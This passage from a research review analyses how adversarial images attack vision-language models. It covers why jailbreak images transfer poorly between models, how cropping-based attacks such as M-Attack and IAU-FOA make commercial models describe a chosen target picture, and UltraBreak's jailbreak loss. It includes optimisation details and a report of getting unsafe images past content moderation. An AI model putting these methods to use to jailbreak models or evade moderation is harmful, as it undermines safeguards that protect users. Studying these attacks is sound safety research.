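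Their last experiment makes extra training an unlikely explanation by itself. They used each of nine closely related models as the target in turn and optimised an image on the other eight. The target's score came close to the maximum for every model except the two-stage one. The attack worked even on the model that had made three passes through the data, so a good deal of extra training did not prevent transfer. But only one two-stage model was tested, and a second would make the inference about connectors much stronger.

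Attacking eight near-copies of the target also worked better than attacking two, even though those two were the models most closely related to it. A larger group helps if its members resemble the target, but attacking eight unrelated models gave no benefit. The researchers call the useful models "highly similar" but say they have no mathematical definition of that similarity.

An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model. Near-copies are easier to get if a company built its service by lightly fine-tuning an open VLM, because an attacker who identifies that VLM could train variants of it. The experiment didn't include such a service.

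### What the failure leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues write that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they say a different optimisation method might have changed the findings considerably. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents one such method, UltraBreak, which is meant to overcome the poor transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested no closed models, so their experiment doesn't measure how often a jailbreak image would work on GPT-4o or Gemini.

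Schaeffer and colleagues' result conflicted with an earlier claim by Niu and colleagues, who had optimised images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported that the images also jailbroke other open VLMs, including LLaVA. Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a success unless it began with one of a list of refusal phrases, so even nonsense could pass. They also gave no success rates for the target models without an attack. Their rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found for VLMs with no attack.

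Schaeffer and colleagues also sent LLaVA one of the prompts that Niu and colleagues had used to illustrate transfer, but without any image. The model produced an almost identical answer. This shows that the example wasn't evidence of transfer, but it doesn't refute the whole claim, because they repeated only one example.

### Too many possible images

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images might fail to transfer because the attacker has so many possible images to choose from. A typical optimised text jailbreak has 20 tokens, each chosen from at most 160,000, which gives roughly 10^100 possible texts. Their images have 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, which gives roughly 10^2,000,000 possible images. If very many of these would jailbreak a given model, the optimisation could easily find one that works only on that model. This would also explain why attacking eight models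 at once was no harder than attacking one.

The number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also change many thousands of pixel values, yet they often transfer. The researchers' tests with near-copies show that the resemblance between surrogate and target also matters, since the number of possible images was the same in every test.

### Two networks with the same function

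In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues, including Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, who had also worked on the 2024 study, proposed that whether an attack transfers depends on where it acts. They distinguish between data-space attacks, which change a network's input, and representation-space attacks, which change the vectors the network computes internally. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks don't unless the two networks arrange their internal vectors in similar ways.

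Their formal argument starts with a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers, then computes its output as a weighted sum:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

A second network uses different internal coordinates. Its vector is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and a data-space attack has exactly the same effect on both.

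In a representation-space attack, the attacker adds a vector r to the internal vector. This changes the first network's output by w·r and the second's by w·(Qr). The two effects are the same for every r only if Qᵀw = w, which an arbitrary Q won't satisfy.

In an invented example, two networks each take two inputs, store two internal numbers and compute 3x₁ + x₂. Network A stores the inputs unchanged, as (x₁, x₂). Network B stores them as (−x₂, x₁), which is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees.

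| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Internal vector for the input (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Output | 7 | 7 |
| Output after adding 1 to the first input | 10 | 10 |
| Output after adding 1 to the first internal number | 10 | 6 |

Changing the input raises both outputs by 3. Changing the first internal number raises A's output by 3 but lowers B's by 1, because that number has a different role in each network.

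With many dimensions and a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second network's output in the wrong direction as in the right one, and it is very unlikely to have a large effect. For H = 4,096, the probability that even a tenth of the original effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. Real networks also don't compute exactly the same function, so even data-space attacks transfer imperfectly.

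### Attacks on classifiers and language models

To test the distinction, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting values. They looked for a single change that would move 20 pictures from one class into another. A change to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the one they had attacked, or slightly less well. A change to an internal layer worked on the attacked classifier but had little or no effect on the others. Changes to the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there.

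The pixel changes may have been very large. The limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, and if these are on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, even the smallest is about 64/255. A change of that size could add a visible pattern resembling the target class, which any good classifier might recognise. The preprint used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the later version listed for ICLR 2026, reports the same failure of representation-space attacks with ImageNet classifiers.

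For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors given to the model in place of word vectors. They optimised 80 such vectors on one model and tested them on other models whose word vectors had the same length. Across eight independently developed models, the soft prompts almost never made another model's answers more harmful. The attacks were also unstable and sometimes failed even on the model they were made for.

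Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several points, producing 13 related models. Many of the soft prompts worked as well on another of these models as on the original target.

They measured the cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same text, which was above 0.9 within the family and below 0.05 for independent models. They also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities among many inputs and doesn't change when one model's vectors are rotated. Some independent pairs had a CKA of up to 0.99 despite their low cosine similarity, so they may organise information in much the same way but in different coordinates, like networks A and B. That fits the formal argument, although members of a fine-tuned family also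 resemble one another in almost every other respect.

### Text, images and the connector

Next, the team optimised text jailbreaks on pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tried them on 14 others, with no image in the prompt. Even a single text's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the other models. Transfer seemed stronger between VLMs with the same language model, and sharing an encoder made little difference. Text jailbreaks can transfer between the kind of VLMs between which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer.

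The contrast fits the theory, but it could also arise because images give the attacker so much freedom that an optimised image ends up tailored to a single model. There are far fewer possible texts than images, so this is less likely to happen with an optimised text. One could test between the two explanations by restricting images to about as many possibilities as the texts and checking whether they begin to transfer.

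Gupta and colleagues also tested an attack that skipped the encoder and connector. They took the vectors that the connector had produced for an image and altered them directly, using only the language model. These altered vectors did transfer to other models. The researchers conclude that the language models are similar enough for the attack to transfer, but that the connector prevents this when the attack starts from pixels.

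That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for soft prompts, which also enter the language model as vectors but didn't transfer between independent models. The language models may explain the difference. VLMs built on the same language model had very similar final-layer vectors for the same picture, so they may also respond similarly to vectors inserted after the connector.

The preprint's summary of this experiment is also misleading. According to the abstract, attacks can transfer when VLMs are aligned enough after the connector, but no pair of VLMs the researchers measured had that alignment. Their successful attack bypassed the connectors, so it doesn't show that a pixel attack would succeed between VLMs whose connectors were aligned. The abstract of the later version makes the stronger claim that aligning the representations restores transfer for image jailbreaks.

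### Whether a pixel attack acts on representations

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of these VLMs, while an image acts on the language model more like an implant in a human brain. They are responding to the objection that a jailbreak image changes pixels, which are an input, so by the paper's own definition it is a data-space attack and should transfer. The later version adds that models turn words into vectors through a shared kind of discrete vocabulary, whereas each model has its own connector for images.

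The reply leaves a gap, because the formal argument adds the same vector inside both networks. An attacker who changes pixels never does that. Each VLM computes its own response to the altered image, and for an altered image x + δ the shift in the vectors that reach the language model is

Δ = W·E(x + δ) − W·E(x)

with that model's own encoder E and connector W. If one VLM were simply a rotated copy of another, its Δ would be rotated too, its language model would undo the rotation, and the jailbreak would transfer perfectly. In the table of networks A and B, this is the row where the input changes and both outputs rise to 10. Different internal coordinates are therefore not enough to stop a pixel attack.

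Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly permuting a model's weights might block attacks of this kind, but the same point casts doubt on that defence. If the permutation leaves the model's function unchanged, it would block an attacker who inserts vectors, but an adversarial image would work exactly as before.

The explanation holds only if the VLMs also respond differently to the altered image, which is plausible. Training makes VLMs respond similarly to ordinary pictures, because they all have to describe those correctly, but it constrains a connector's response to strange pixel patterns much less. Two connectors could therefore turn the same jailbreak image into unrelated shifts. The shift in the target would then be close to a random direction relative to its language model, and the calculation for random rotations would be a fair approximation.

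The later version's abstract states directly that the changes to an image produce "geometrically orthogonal embedding vectors across models". The preprint's measurements don't establish this, because they compare the vectors for 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures rather than the shifts that adversarial changes cause. A direct test would compute Δ for the same jailbreak image in several VLMs that share a language model, and check whether the shifts are more alike in pairs of models where the image transfers.

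Other experiments indirectly support the idea that similarity between models controls transfer. The two-stage model differed from its relatives mainly in how its connector was trained, and even an attack on eight of those relatives failed on it. Rashid and Dasu's images transferred much better after the surrogate was trained to imitate the target, but those images imitated particular harmful pictures and weren't universal jailbreaks.

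There is also evidence that an attack can work through internal representations and still transfer. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich and colleagues chose pixel changes for their effect on a classifier's internal features. Their method beat competition-winning methods by more than 30% on measures of targeted attack, which they took as a sign that well-trained classifiers have similar abstract representations. Attacks that make VLMs misdescribe a picture also pass through the encoder and connector, yet they often transfer to closed models, so a model-specific connector can't be enough to prevent transfer.

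Gupta and colleagues note that the image attacks known to transfer have easier goals than their own. Some only need to produce toxic text, while others aim for a single output or change what the picture visibly shows. A universal jailbreak has to override how the model handles any request, and the researchers suggest that this may make the images fit one model too closely. They don't know which of these differences matters most.

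The connector also can't explain every failure. Javier Rando and colleagues found that jailbreak images transferred poorly between versions of Chameleon, a VLM that has no separate connector and processes images and text together in one network. Gupta and colleagues suspect that models of this type also differ in how they represent images internally, but they didn't test any. They write that most of the largest commercial models use this design. If so, results from jailbreak-image experiments on VLMs with a separate connector may not apply to those commercial models.

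Transfer could also become easier over time. Some researchers argue that the internal representations of different models grow more alike as the models get larger. If that is true of how models represent images, Gupta and colleagues' theory predicts that jailbreak images will transfer more often between future models, even if the attacks don't improve.

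## Images that make closed models describe something else

In October 2024, Jiaming Zhang and colleagues released AnyAttack, a method for altering a photograph so that a VLM describes a different picture chosen by the attacker. They trained a neural network to make the alterations, first on a very large set of images and then on a smaller one. Li and colleagues later tested AnyAttack with changes to each pixel value limited to 16/255 of the full range. It succeeded on 42% of images with GPT-4o, 48% with Gemini 2.0 and 23% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while two older attacks, AttackVLM and SSA-CWA, never exceeded 9%.

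AnyAttack's alterations were easy to see. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, showed ten people 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, and asked each person to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of AnyAttack's images but only 30% of those made with M-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in March 2025.

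M-Attack and its successors provide the best evidence that adversarial images transfer from open models to closed ones, but jailbreak images have rarely transferred even between open models.

### Why shapeless noise failed

AttackVLM introduced the basic method in 2023. The attacker chooses a target picture, alters the source photograph until an open vision encoder produces similar vectors for both, and hopes the closed model's encoder will do the same.

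This rarely worked on commercial models. Li and colleagues found that the pixel changes in failed images from AttackVLM, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack were distributed almost uniformly, with no clear structure. The changes often had no effect on the commercial models' descriptions. In other cases they only made the descriptions vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Such vague descriptions made up 6% to 21% of the failures on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% of those on Gemini 2.0.

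M-Attack compares parts of pictures instead of whole ones. At each step it takes a random crop of the altered photograph and another of the target picture, enlarges both to full size, and adjusts the pixels so that the encoders' vectors for the two crops become more alike. With m encoders f₁ to f_m, the attacker maximises

(1/m) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(crop(x + δ)), fⱼ(crop(x_target)) ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

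Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The program draws new crops at every step. An alteration that works only on the whole picture loses its effect after cropping, so the optimisation tends to produce changes that carry the target's content in many overlapping regions. These changes build up most in the centre, which nearly every crop includes.

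Li and colleagues tested this explanation by switching the cropping on and off for each picture. Without any cropping, the surrogates' vectors for the altered photograph and the target were the most similar, but the attack transferred worst, apparently because the optimisation had found a solution that suited only those encoders. Cropping only the target helped little, whereas cropping only the altered photograph worked almost as well as cropping both. Rotating or shifting the photograph also gave decent results, but changing its colours did not.

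M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and on 94% with o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It succeeded on 78% with Gemini 2.0, but on only 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting Claude 3.7 reason first only lowered the attack's success rate to 35%. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives little protection because it takes place in text, after the same vision component has processed the image.

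Claude's low rates were due in large part to the choice of surrogate encoders. These encoders cut an image into a grid of square patches, whose size varies by encoder. When Li and colleagues removed the encoder with the largest patches from M-Attack, the attack's success rate fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues later attacked Claude 3.7 with pairs of encoders. A pair with large patches succeeded 70% of the time and the pairs with smaller patches at most 16%, so testing only small-patch encoders would have made Claude 3.7 seem far more resistant than it was.

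### What counts as a match

Li and colleagues score an attempt by having the attacked model describe both the altered photograph and the target picture. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counts as a success. The rating instructions define what the scores mean, so readers can see how similar two descriptions must be to pass a given threshold. The success rates below come from a test with 1,000 images.

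| Threshold | Meaning of scores just above it | M-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Same general theme, different descriptions | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% | 41.9% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, with details missing or another perspective | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
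| 0.8 | Same subject, closely related descriptions | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

About 29% of the images counted as fooling GPT-4o at the 0.3 threshold drew descriptions that were, on the judge's scale, related to the target but not clearly about the same subject. The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's rate is twice AnyAttack's at 0.3 and more than seven times as high at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack is slightly ahead at 0.3 (21.1% to 19.4%), although M-Attack led in the smaller 100-image test.

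The rates at a threshold of 0.4 are the same as those at 0.5, and the rates at 0.6 are the same as those at 0.7. The judge evidently gave only a few distinct scores, so a small change in the threshold can have no effect or a very large one.

Keyword matching is a more concrete test. People write a few keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model looks for those words or close equivalents in the description. Suppose the altered photograph shows an empty street and the attacked model describes a boy at a table with a slice of cake. That description matches "kid" and "cake" but not "eating". It passes the two looser versions of the test, which require at least one keyword and at least half of them, but fails the strict version, which requires all of them.

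M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues' successor to M-Attack, succeeds much less often when a description must match every keyword rather than at least one. On GPT-6 Astra, descriptions matched at least one keyword for 69% of images and every keyword for 20%. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 99% and 48%. Success rates based on similarity scores were 60% for GPT-6 Astra and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

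Chance explains little of these results. AttackVLM, which barely works on these models, had a similarity success rate of at most 2% on GPT-6 Astra in the same study. The model's descriptions still matched at least one keyword for about 14% of AttackVLM's images, so the loosest keyword test is much easier to pass by chance than the similarity test.

Both measures test only whether the target appears in the description, not whether the original subject has disappeared. The similarity judge is told to be lenient about extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. If a model reported a child eating cake in a street, the attack could count as a success even though the model had also described the real street.

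### Steadier steps in M-Attack-V2

Zhao and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on M-Attack, found that its optimisation was erratic. Successive crops usually share much of the same picture, but their gradients in the shared area had a cosine similarity close to zero, so each step was almost unrelated to the one before.

They attribute the problem partly to the patches. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes the pixels in every patch, which changes the attention between patches and therefore the gradient. Cropping the target picture makes the problem worse because it changes the goal from step to step.

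M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from several crops at each step. The gradient for crop k is gₖ = μ + ξₖ, where μ is the part that all crops have in common and ξₖ is peculiar to that crop. If σ² is the variance of a single gradient and ρ the average correlation between the peculiar parts, then the variance of the average over K crops satisfies

Var ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

If the peculiar parts are unrelated (ρ = 0), ten crops reduce the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.2, ten crops lower the bound only to 0.28σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.2σ². The result applies only to the surrogates, so experiments are needed to show whether steadier steps also transfer better.

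V2's other changes serve the same purpose. It crops the target picture only slightly, adds a couple of similar pictures as extra targets, and carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. It also uses four CLIP encoders, chosen after tests of several combinations, while M-Attack used three. Together these changes raised the similarity between successive gradients from about zero to about 0.2.

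In the main comparison, with 100 pairs of source and target pictures, V2 raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. With 1,000 pairs the rates were lower, but V2 still outperformed M-Attack, by 53% to 28% on GPT-6 Astra and by 52% to 26% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack with parts removed on two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna. Without averaging over crops, the rate fell from 68% to 57% on Astra and from 58% to 44% on Luna. The evidence for carrying over earlier gradients is weaker, since removing that part lowered the rate by 12 points on Luna but raised it by 2 on Astra.

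A smaller budget weakens the attack considerably. V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images with the three GPT-6 models at 8/255, and on 13% to 20% at 4/255. People who knew that some pictures might be altered identified 42% of V2's images at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. They wrongly flagged only 2% of unaltered pictures at 16/255, so they weren't simply guessing.

When Zhao and colleagues used V2 to alter chest X-rays rather than ordinary photographs, GPT-4o described the target picture 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 95% and Claude 3.7 83%.

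### More varied surrogates and finer matching

*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack* (2026), or MPCAttack, uses a wider range of surrogates. It combines CLIP encoders, which learned by matching images with captions, with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and InternVL3-1B, a small complete VLM. An alteration that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one training method.

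Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of these surrogates from that of the attack method. When they added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to V2's CLIP encoders, its success rate rose by 7 to 14 points on the three GPT-6 models. With exactly the same surrogates as MPCAttack, V2 scored 24 to 32 points higher than MPCAttack on those models. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both attacks scored at least 98%, too close to the maximum to show which is stronger.

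Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also use a mix of surrogates, but they compare the pictures in finer detail. Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches one vector for the whole picture and also the vectors for its patches, which it first groups into ten clusters. To decide which cluster should resemble which, it looks for the cheapest way to pair them:

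minimise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − Sᵢⱼ)

Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between cluster i of the altered picture and cluster j of the target, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight that the attack gives to that pair. In standard optimal transport, every cluster must use up its full weight, so a patch of sky would have to match something in the target even if the target shows a kitchen. IAU-FOA relaxes this rule for clusters that have no good counterpart.

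IAU-FOA also brightens, darkens and tints copies of the altered picture during optimisation, so that the alteration doesn't depend on one exact rendering. On six commercial models, leaving out these copies lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%, and leaving out the cluster matching lowered it to 69.2%. Making every cluster use its full weight lowered it by only about 4 points. Jia and colleagues prove that a step based on the cheapest pairing brings the victim model closer to the target than one based on uniform pairing. But the proof assumes that the surrogates and the victim respond in related ways, which nobody outside the company can check for a closed model.

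In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on five newer commercial models, with 1,000 pairs for each. It averaged 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack and 41.7% for M-Attack-V2. Its rates ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Earlier attacks compare images by the output of an encoder's final layer. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the late layers of two CLIP encoders with those of two open VLMs, using centred kernel alignment, the measure that Gupta and colleagues had applied to language models. Surrogate and victim were not always most similar at their final layers.

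Their attack, O-Attack, therefore matches the target across several late layers. It uses both the target picture and written descriptions of it, and it penalises alterations that work much better on some surrogates than on others. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, O-Attack had an average success rate of 77.1% on ten frontier commercial models, against 36.2% for M-Attack with the same encoders. On GPT-5.4, O-Attack reached 77.2% and M-Attack 29.1%. In one example, a single altered photograph led six commercial models to describe a market scene, whether they were asked to describe the picture or to answer a question about it. Nie and colleagues also report that the attack got unsafe images past content moderation.

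PRAF-Attack, by Haobo Wang and colleagues (2026), processes the images at progressively changing resolutions and adapts how it matches their features.

All these attacks compute a new alteration for every photograph. In *Make Anything Match Your Target*, Hui Lu and colleagues (2026) instead learn a universal perturbation that, unlike LAMP's, steers any photograph towards a chosen target. On GPT-4o, it succeeded with 61.7% of the images they hadn't used to learn it, compared with 38.0% for the baseline.

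### Success rates by target model

Every attack in the table had a perturbation budget of 16/255. The success rates depend on a similarity-score threshold, which Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues set at 0.3 and Jia and colleagues set at 0.5. Where a cell has two figures, they come from tests with 100 and 1,000 pairs.

| Target model | Test | Judge and threshold | Pairs | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
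|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues, 2025 | GPTScore, 0.3 | 100 / 1,000 | 95% / 87% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | same | same | 100 / 1,000 | 78% / 76% | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | same | same | 100 / 1,000 | 29% / 19% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | same | same | 100 | 95% | – | – | – |
| o1 | same | same | 100 | 94% | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | same | same | 100 | 37% | – | – | – |
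| GPT-5, low reasoning | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o, 0.3 | 100 | 98% | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Jia and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o, 0.5 | 1,000 | 22% | 38% | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | same | same | 1,000 | 29% | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | same | same | 1,000 | 43% | 63% | 62% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | same | same | 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 72% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | same | same | 1,000 | 31% | 51% | 68% | 79% |
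| Gemini 3.5 Flash | same | same | 1,000 | 31% | 53% | 67% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Jia and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-4o, 0.5 | 1,000 | – | 25% | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | same | same | 1,000 | – | 32% | 32% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | same | same | 1,000 | – | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | same | same | 1,000 | – | 67% | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | same | same | 1,000 | – | 55% | 71% | 81% |
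| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.3 | 100 / 1,000 | 40% / 28% | 60% / 53% | 48% / – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | same | same | 100 / 1,000 | 40% / 26% | 61% / 52% | 38% / – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | same | same | 100 / 1,000 | 24% / 32% | 76% / 61% | 49% / – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | same | same | 100 | 85% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | same | same | 100 / 1,000 | 95% / 87% | 98% / 97% | 100% / – | – |
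| Gemini 3.8 Flash | same | same | 100 / 1,000 | 88% / 72% | 95% / 88% | 100% / – | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol is both a target and the judge in the newest tests. As the judge, it receives only the written descriptions, not the altered images, which makes the overlap less of a concern.

### The same attack in different papers

AnyAttack is an example of how much an attack's success rate can vary for reasons unrelated to the target model. Li and colleagues measured a rate of 42% on GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues measured 28% on GPT-6 Astra. But Jia and colleagues report 0.9% on GPT-5.5, which was released between those two models.

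The stricter threshold accounts for part of the drop, since it lowered AnyAttack's result on GPT-4o from 42% to 8%. The rest may come from how Jia and colleagues ran the attack. They gave almost every competing attack the same surrogate models as IAU-FOA, but AnyAttack relies on a network that its developers had already trained with their own surrogates.

AdvDiffVLM, another older attack, instead had a higher success rate in Jia and colleagues' tests. It succeeded with 32% of images on Claude Opus 4.8, compared with at most 2% on the commercial models that Li and colleagues tested. Jia and colleagues used a stricter threshold but exempted AdvDiffVLM from the 16/255 limit.

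Researchers re-running another team's attack may also lack materials it needs. Zhao and colleagues tested a 2026 method called SGHA-Attack, which scored between 1% and 4% on six commercial models. Its developers hadn't released the generated pictures it uses as reference points, so Zhao and colleagues had to use the official substitute. Their figures may therefore understate what the original can do.

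The two comparisons of M-Attack-V2 with MPCAttack are harder to reconcile. Both used identical surrogates for the two attacks. In the study by V2's developers, V2 led by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models. In the study by Jia and colleagues, the attacks tied on the GPT-5 models, and MPCAttack led by about 15 points on the Gemini models. Both results could be right because the target models and thresholds differ, but an independent team would have to run both attacks on the same models to resolve the disagreement.

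Rates also vary within one study. Zhao and colleagues report a 76% success rate for V2 on GPT-6 Luna in their main comparison but 58% in their test of different budgets, although both list the same limit of 16/255. With 100 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce an 18-point gap. The corresponding rates on GPT-6 Astra, 60% and 68%, could easily differ by chance, because a measured rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 69%. The results with 1,000 pairs deserve more weight.

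Small samples can also be easier than large ones. When Jia and colleagues tested six commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% with 100 pairs and 75.0% with 1,000. V2 and MPCAttack each fell by about 10 points too, so the smaller set evidently contained easier pairs.

Jia and colleagues used results from those same six models to choose some of IAU-FOA's settings, which could have favoured it. But IAU-FOA led MPCAttack by 16 points on those six and by 21 points on the five models they added in August, which they had not used to choose settings. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain its lead.

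The studies agree most closely on M-Attack, for which Nie and colleagues report a rate of 29% on GPT-5.4 and Jia and colleagues report 22%. This 7-point gap is small compared with the differences between attacks. Still, O-Attack's 77% on GPT-5.4 and IAU-FOA's 67% come from different studies, so they aren't a reliable basis for ranking the two attacks.

### Whether newer models are harder to fool

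OpenAI's models seem to have become harder for M-Attack to fool. It succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-5 but only 22% to 29% on GPT-5.4, and 28% on GPT-6 Astra with 1,000 pairs. A stricter threshold can't explain the whole drop, because moving from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o by only 25 points, and the tests on GPT-6 Astra kept the 0.3 threshold. The newer judge wasn't simply stricter either, since it passed 95% of M-Attack's attempts on Grok 4.7. The cause could be a new vision encoder, a different way of resizing images or deliberate training against such attacks.

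By contrast, M-Attack's success rate on Claude rose overall, from 29% on Claude 3.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rise wasn't steady, since the first version of the M-Attack-V2 paper reported only 8% for M-Attack on Claude 4.0. The surrogates' patch size mattered a lot for Claude 3.7, so these swings may reflect changes in how closely Claude's encoder resembles M-Attack's surrogates more than changes in Claude's general robustness.

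A low success rate for an old attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. GPT-5.4 looked fairly resistant when tested with M-Attack, but IAU-FOA fooled it two times in three. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-5 was 100% at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image, sometimes detected an odd-looking area and inspected it, but its answer was still close to the target picture.

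### One altered image in each prompt

Each of these attacks sends one altered image, rather than several together. Li, Zhao, Jia and their respective colleagues give the model the image and ask what it shows, and Nie and colleagues define their attack as a single altered image. The attacks use the several crops in V2, the tinted copies in IAU-FOA and the extra target pictures only during optimisation. Each pair of pictures yields one altered image, so the high rates, unlike MLAI's, don't depend on repeated tries with different images.

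An attacker could put several photographs in one prompt, all altered to make the model describe the same target. The model might then describe the target more confidently, or it might detect something odd that the pictures have in common.

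## Jailbreak images on commercial models in 2026

Images designed to make a model misdescribe them often work on closed models, whereas jailbreak images had mostly failed to transfer even between open ones. Two papers from early 2026 report more success. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Kaiyuan Cui and colleagues) presents an attack called UltraBreak. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) reports a success rate of 58.5% across 17 models and 52.8% on the nine commercial ones.

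UltraBreak's image transfers to several open models. Its gains on commercial models are small and could come from the text sent with the image. Multi-Faceted Attack combines an image with other components, and Yang and colleagues don't report results on commercial models for the image alone.

### Images that fit one model too closely

The usual loss for a jailbreak image depends on the probability of the attacker's exact target words. For example, an attacker might want a model to call a restaurant "excellent". If the model gives that word a probability of 1% and "superb" a probability of 90%, the loss is still high, at −ln(0.01) or about 4.6, even though the two words mean almost the same thing. Cui and colleagues argue that such a loss has a jagged surface with many local minima. The optimisation can end in a minimum that exists only for the surrogate, and the image then fails on other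 models.

UltraBreak's loss depends on meaning instead. In a language model, words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. At each position in the answer, the loss averages the vectors of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, and measures the angle between this average and a blend of the vectors for the rest of the target answer. "Superb" counts as nearly right, so a small change to the image is less likely to make the loss jump.

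The attack also restricts the image by moving, turning and resizing it at random during optimisation, and by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The finished image contains patterns that look like letters, whereas an image optimised without these restrictions has no clear structure. Cui and colleagues suggest that the patterns transfer because many VLMs learn to read text in pictures.

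Plots of the surrogate's loss along two random directions in the space of possible images show that the usual loss is jagged and the new one is much smoother. The plots support the claim about the surrogate but don't show how the loss behaves on any other model.

Restricting the image seems to matter at least as much as smoothing the loss, although Cui and colleagues emphasise the smoothing in their conclusion. When they kept the smoother loss but removed the restrictions, the average success rate on unseen models fell by 20 points on one set of requests and 28 on another. When they kept the restrictions but removed the smoother loss, it fell by 16 and 17 points.

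### UltraBreak on open models

Cui and colleagues optimised one image on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, and used it for every request. They tested it on five other open VLMs from four model families and scored the responses with a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, the average success rate across the five models was 52%, up from 6% without an attack. Two older attacks that optimise images, VAJM and UMK, had success rates of 5% to 6%.

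UltraBreak also rewords each request, so those figures don't isolate the image. A separate test on four of the unseen models gives a better idea of what the pixels contribute:

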